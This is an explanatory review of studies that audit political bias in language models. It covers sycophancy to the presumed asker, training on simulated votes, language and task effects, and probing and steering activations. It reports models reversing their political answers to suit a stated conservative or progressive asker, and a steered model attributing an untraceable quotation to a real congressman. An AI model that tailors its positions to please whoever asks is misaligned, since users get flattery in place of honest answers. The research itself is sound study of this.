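In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the identity of the person asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, and Pew's surveys of the American public.

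The survey questions measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. With no identity stated, each of the six models answered more like Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of the 1,540 questions. The models also leaned left on the other two instruments.

The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties and added one sentence to each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

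| Stated identity | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. On the Political Compass Test, the conservative sentence moved all six models except GPT-4o to the right of centre.

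Törnberg and Schimmel describe the shift to the right as eight times as large as the shift to the left, based on average shifts of 0.081 and 0.010 on a measure of distance between answers. The percentages show a smaller imbalance, which arises partly because a model that starts at 75 per cent can rise by only 25 points but can fall by 75. The progressive sentence closed at least a third of the remaining gap to 100 per cent in every model, so it had more effect than the eightfold ratio suggests.

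Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were adapting their answers to the asker's presumed views. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no identity stated, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the progressive asker and 19 per cent for the conservative one. When asked who was likely to be asking, the models described a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94 per cent of replies. On this account, part of the left-wing lean in ordinary audits comes from models tailoring their answers to a presumed left-wing auditor.

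A simpler explanation is that the models treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed. Their best evidence that it was not the only cause is a version in which the asker was a researcher at a progressive or conservative think tank. This is harder to interpret as a request for role-play, but it produced the same pattern with smaller shifts. The follow-up is weaker evidence, because a model can predict what someone wants to hear without basing its own answer on that prediction.

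They also report a correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model leaned at first and how far right it moved for the conservative. They argue that a model with a fixed ideology should have resisted more. But if the sentence brought all six models to a similar end point for any reason, those that started further left would still have moved further. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the models were pleasing the asker or following an instruction.

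The left-wing lean was still a stable default. Describing the asker as an academic auditor changed the results by no more than 5 points, and describing them as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" also made little difference. But the lean reversed when the asker was conservative, so it was not a position the models held on most of these questions. Even when a conservative asked, the models stayed closer to Democrats on 14 to 43 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. An auditor could usefully list those questions and test them in other languages and tasks. The models answered with a single letter, so the experiment could not show whether their voice changed too.

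These results make a single audit score hard to interpret. According to Törnberg and Schimmel, the score combines the model's usual political lean, its adjustment to whoever it assumes is asking, and the balance of left-wing and right-wing questions. They classify 36 Political Compass statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that tends to agree with statements would score further right. An auditor should instead report a score for each type of asker and how much the score changes between them.

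### Training a model to win votes

A model's voice can also change through training. *Moloch's Bargain* tested this with Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models. Each model wrote pairs of campaign statements based on the biographies of real congressional candidates. GPT-4o mini then played 20 voters, who chose between the statements in each pair, and the researchers trained each model on the winning statements. In another version, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.

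The trained models won 52.4 to 54.9 per cent of head-to-head contests with their untrained versions. GPT-4o checked statements for 1,024 new candidates and found populist language more often after training:

| Model | Before training | Trained on winning statements | Also trained on voters' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

The paper's summary reports a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. Llama had the 4.9 per cent gain in vote share, with an 8.5 per cent rise in populist rhetoric. Qwen had the 12.5 per cent rise in populist rhetoric, an increase of 3.3 percentage points, but gained only 2.4 points in vote share.

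With 1,024 statements, chance could move a difference like this by up to about 2 points, so the results for Llama are weak by themselves. The increase is more convincing because it also appeared in all four trained models when the researchers repeated the experiment with voters described only by traits such as age and income. Still, simulated voters, who in the main experiment included characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, are a poor guide to how much populism would help in a real election.

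The researchers asked GPT-4o only whether a statement used "charged populist language", with examples including "take back" and "fight for the people", so they did not measure policy positions. A candidate could use either phrase to argue for or against a wealth tax. The models also had to stay faithful to the biographies, which often described the candidate's politics, so even a change of policy in the statements would not have revealed the models' own positions.

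The experiment therefore shows that training changed the models' voice, but its effect on their position is unknown. An auditor could measure that effect by asking the models about the wealth tax before and after training, in tasks that mention no candidate. If populist language increased but support for the tax stayed the same, training would have changed only the voice. Competition for votes could also push a model towards whatever policy the simulated voters preferred, which would be a change of position.

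### Changing the language

Lim and Röttger found that models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), Kamińska and Klynina looked for a similar effect with ten Russian narratives about Ukraine, such as the claim that Ukrainians and Russians are one people. They tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models built from it. Lapa and MamayLM were adapted for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian.

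Kamińska and Klynina asked models to divide 100 per cent, for each narrative, between the Russian claim and the opposing position, which they treat as factual. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with either a detailed analytical prompt or a short conversational one. With the analytical prompt in Russian, Lapa, which was adapted for Ukrainian speakers, gave the factual position an average of only 50.5 per cent, while Saiga, which was adapted for Russian speakers, gave it 78 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect.

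The next table shows how far each model's average was from the average of all four models, in percentage points.

| Language of the analytical prompt | Lapa | Saiga | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −9.5 | +5.5 | 15.0 |
| Ukrainian | −12.0 | +7.0 | 19.0 |
| Russian | −18.5 | +9.0 | 27.5 |

Kamińska and Klynina conclude that Lapa moves further from the factual position as the language changes from English to Ukrainian to Russian. The figures do not quite show this, because they are relative to the other models' results in the same language. If the other models had become more favourable to the factual position in Russian, Lapa would have fallen further below the average without changing its answers. But the gap between Lapa and Saiga could have grown only if at least one of them answered differently in different languages.

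The form of the prompt also affected the answer. Asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave the factual position a probability of 75 per cent with the conversational prompt, but 35 per cent with the analytical one. In the analytical answer, it wrote that the evidence for the factual position was much stronger, then gave most of the probability to the other side. A judge that labelled the text would have recorded the opposite position from an auditor who read only the number.

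The models agreed completely on one narrative, the annexation of Crimea. All four gave it 75 per cent with the analytical prompt in Russian. A model can therefore be stable on one claim and unstable on another about the same war. The experiment used only one wording for each format, so differences in translation may explain some of the changes. It also tested historical and political claims about one war rather than left-wing and right-wing policies.

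Language had a milder effect in Debevc and colleagues' questionnaires. It moved the models' coordinates, but a model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner than to the opposite one in all 14 languages. Language may matter more for questions about a country's own history or government, because texts in different languages describe them so differently. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) summarises a study by Buyl and colleagues in which 19 models described thousands of political figures. The ideology of the descriptions depended strongly on linguistic and cultural background, although describing a person does not require an opinion.

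### Changing the task

Models that look similar on questionnaires can look very different on another task. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 42 models to role-play members of the US House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 real bills and resolutions. The models' estimated positions covered nearly the whole range between Democrats and Republicans. GPT 5.4 was among the most conservative, although questionnaires usually place large models on the left. The role may explain part of the difference, since a model has to select what kind of legislator to play.

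Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared three tasks with the same political content. They showed models posts by politicians and asked them to give their stance in five multiple-choice formats, write a reply to the politician, and write a comment to publish with the post. Gemma 3 12B gave the same stance in at least four of the five formats for 1,460 of 2,000 posts. Its reply and comment both matched that stance for only 714 of those posts, or 36 per cent of the 2,000.

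The model's position was not necessarily unstable on every post where the methods disagreed. Two people checked 90 answers to 30 of these posts. In 22 answers, the model agreed or disagreed only weakly, so a small difference in wording could have changed the label. The model missed the main point in ten, said it lacked information in nine and refused in five. The judge that labelled the replies and comments made three mistakes. An auditor should rule out such causes before concluding that a model changes its position between tasks.

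### When consistency and inconsistency mislead

A model may answer consistently out of a habit unrelated to the issue, such as agreeing with whatever it reads. This is probably why one model, DictaLM, never consistently opposed any political group, whether in government or in opposition, in the five countries for which Osman and colleagues published results. Reversed questions can expose this habit, because a model that supports both introducing and abolishing a wealth tax has no position on it.

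Even a model that passes this test may only be repeating what its developers rewarded, which is a good reason not to infer a belief from its consistency. But the behavioural definition does not depend on where a position came from, and users would see the same political lean whether it came from training data, human raters or a deliberate decision by the company.

Inconsistent answers can also be good advice. A sensible answer about a wealth tax depends on the country's existing taxes, so a model may reasonably answer differently when a question in Swedish suggests that the user means Sweden. Someone who asks which party best matches their views should get an answer that depends on those views. The small shifts towards the user's party that the Princeton audit found might include some of this useful personalisation.

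An auditor can tell a stable position from an adopted voice by changing the asker's party while keeping the country, the facts and the request the same. If the model chooses different examples or simpler words, it has adapted its emphasis or style. If it recommends a wealth tax to a Democrat but tells a Republican that Congress should reject it, its position depends on the asker's party. Törnberg and Schimmel's sentence about being a conservative gave the models no new information about any policy, so it is hard to defend the models' reversals as better advice.

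### Looking inside the model

Researchers have also looked for political positions in a model's activations. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to predict each author's party. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe at layer 18 of 32 could tell which was which 93.5 per cent of the time.

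This shows that the model represents the difference between the parties, which it would need to understand political text, but not which party the model favours. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which extracts information about human political preferences from activations, likewise warns that its results do not imply that models hold political beliefs.

Tam then changed the activations while the model was writing. Pushing them in the Democratic direction made the model complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. Pushing them in the Republican direction produced "a nightmare for taxpayers", in a quotation the model attributed to a real congressman but Tam could not trace. But the model opposed repealing Obamacare in both cases, quoting a Democratic politician in one and citing medical organisations in the other.

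The same internal direction therefore affected position in one example and mainly the choice of sources in another, probably because the probe was trained on party labels, which mix topic, vocabulary and position. Removing the direction did not make the model neutral, since it then described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care.

Breaking the activations into narrower features may work better. Tam found one feature that responded to angry, high-conflict language from both parties. Of the 30 tweets that activated it most, 16 came from one party and 14 from the other. This suggests the model may represent heated style separately from party. However, 30 tweets are not much evidence, and the steering experiment did not test this feature by itself.

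Auditors may need to separate political positions from each other as well as from style. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, found that a single left–right direction mixes different issues. In Llama 3 8B, for example, right-wing statements about markets overlapped with left-wing statements about civil liberties. The researchers learned separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models, and used them to steer the models' answers. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B moved its questionnaire answers in the intended direction across 11 wordings. Steering shows that researchers can push a model towards a side, but not whether it would favour that side without the push.

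Auditors cannot yet tell from a model's internals whether it holds a position. Huang, Padó and Weeber could undo the effects of rewording by swapping activations, but they did not find a separate component for style. A better test would be to train a probe on only plain passages to distinguish support for the wealth tax from opposition, then try it on populist ones. If the probe still worked, the model would represent the position independently of the style. The auditor could then apply the probe while the model listed ways to reduce a deficit, and check whether removing the direction that represents the position changed how the model treated the tax in its list. If that treatment changed but the style did not, that would be good evidence that the position had influenced the answer even though the model was not asked for an opinion.
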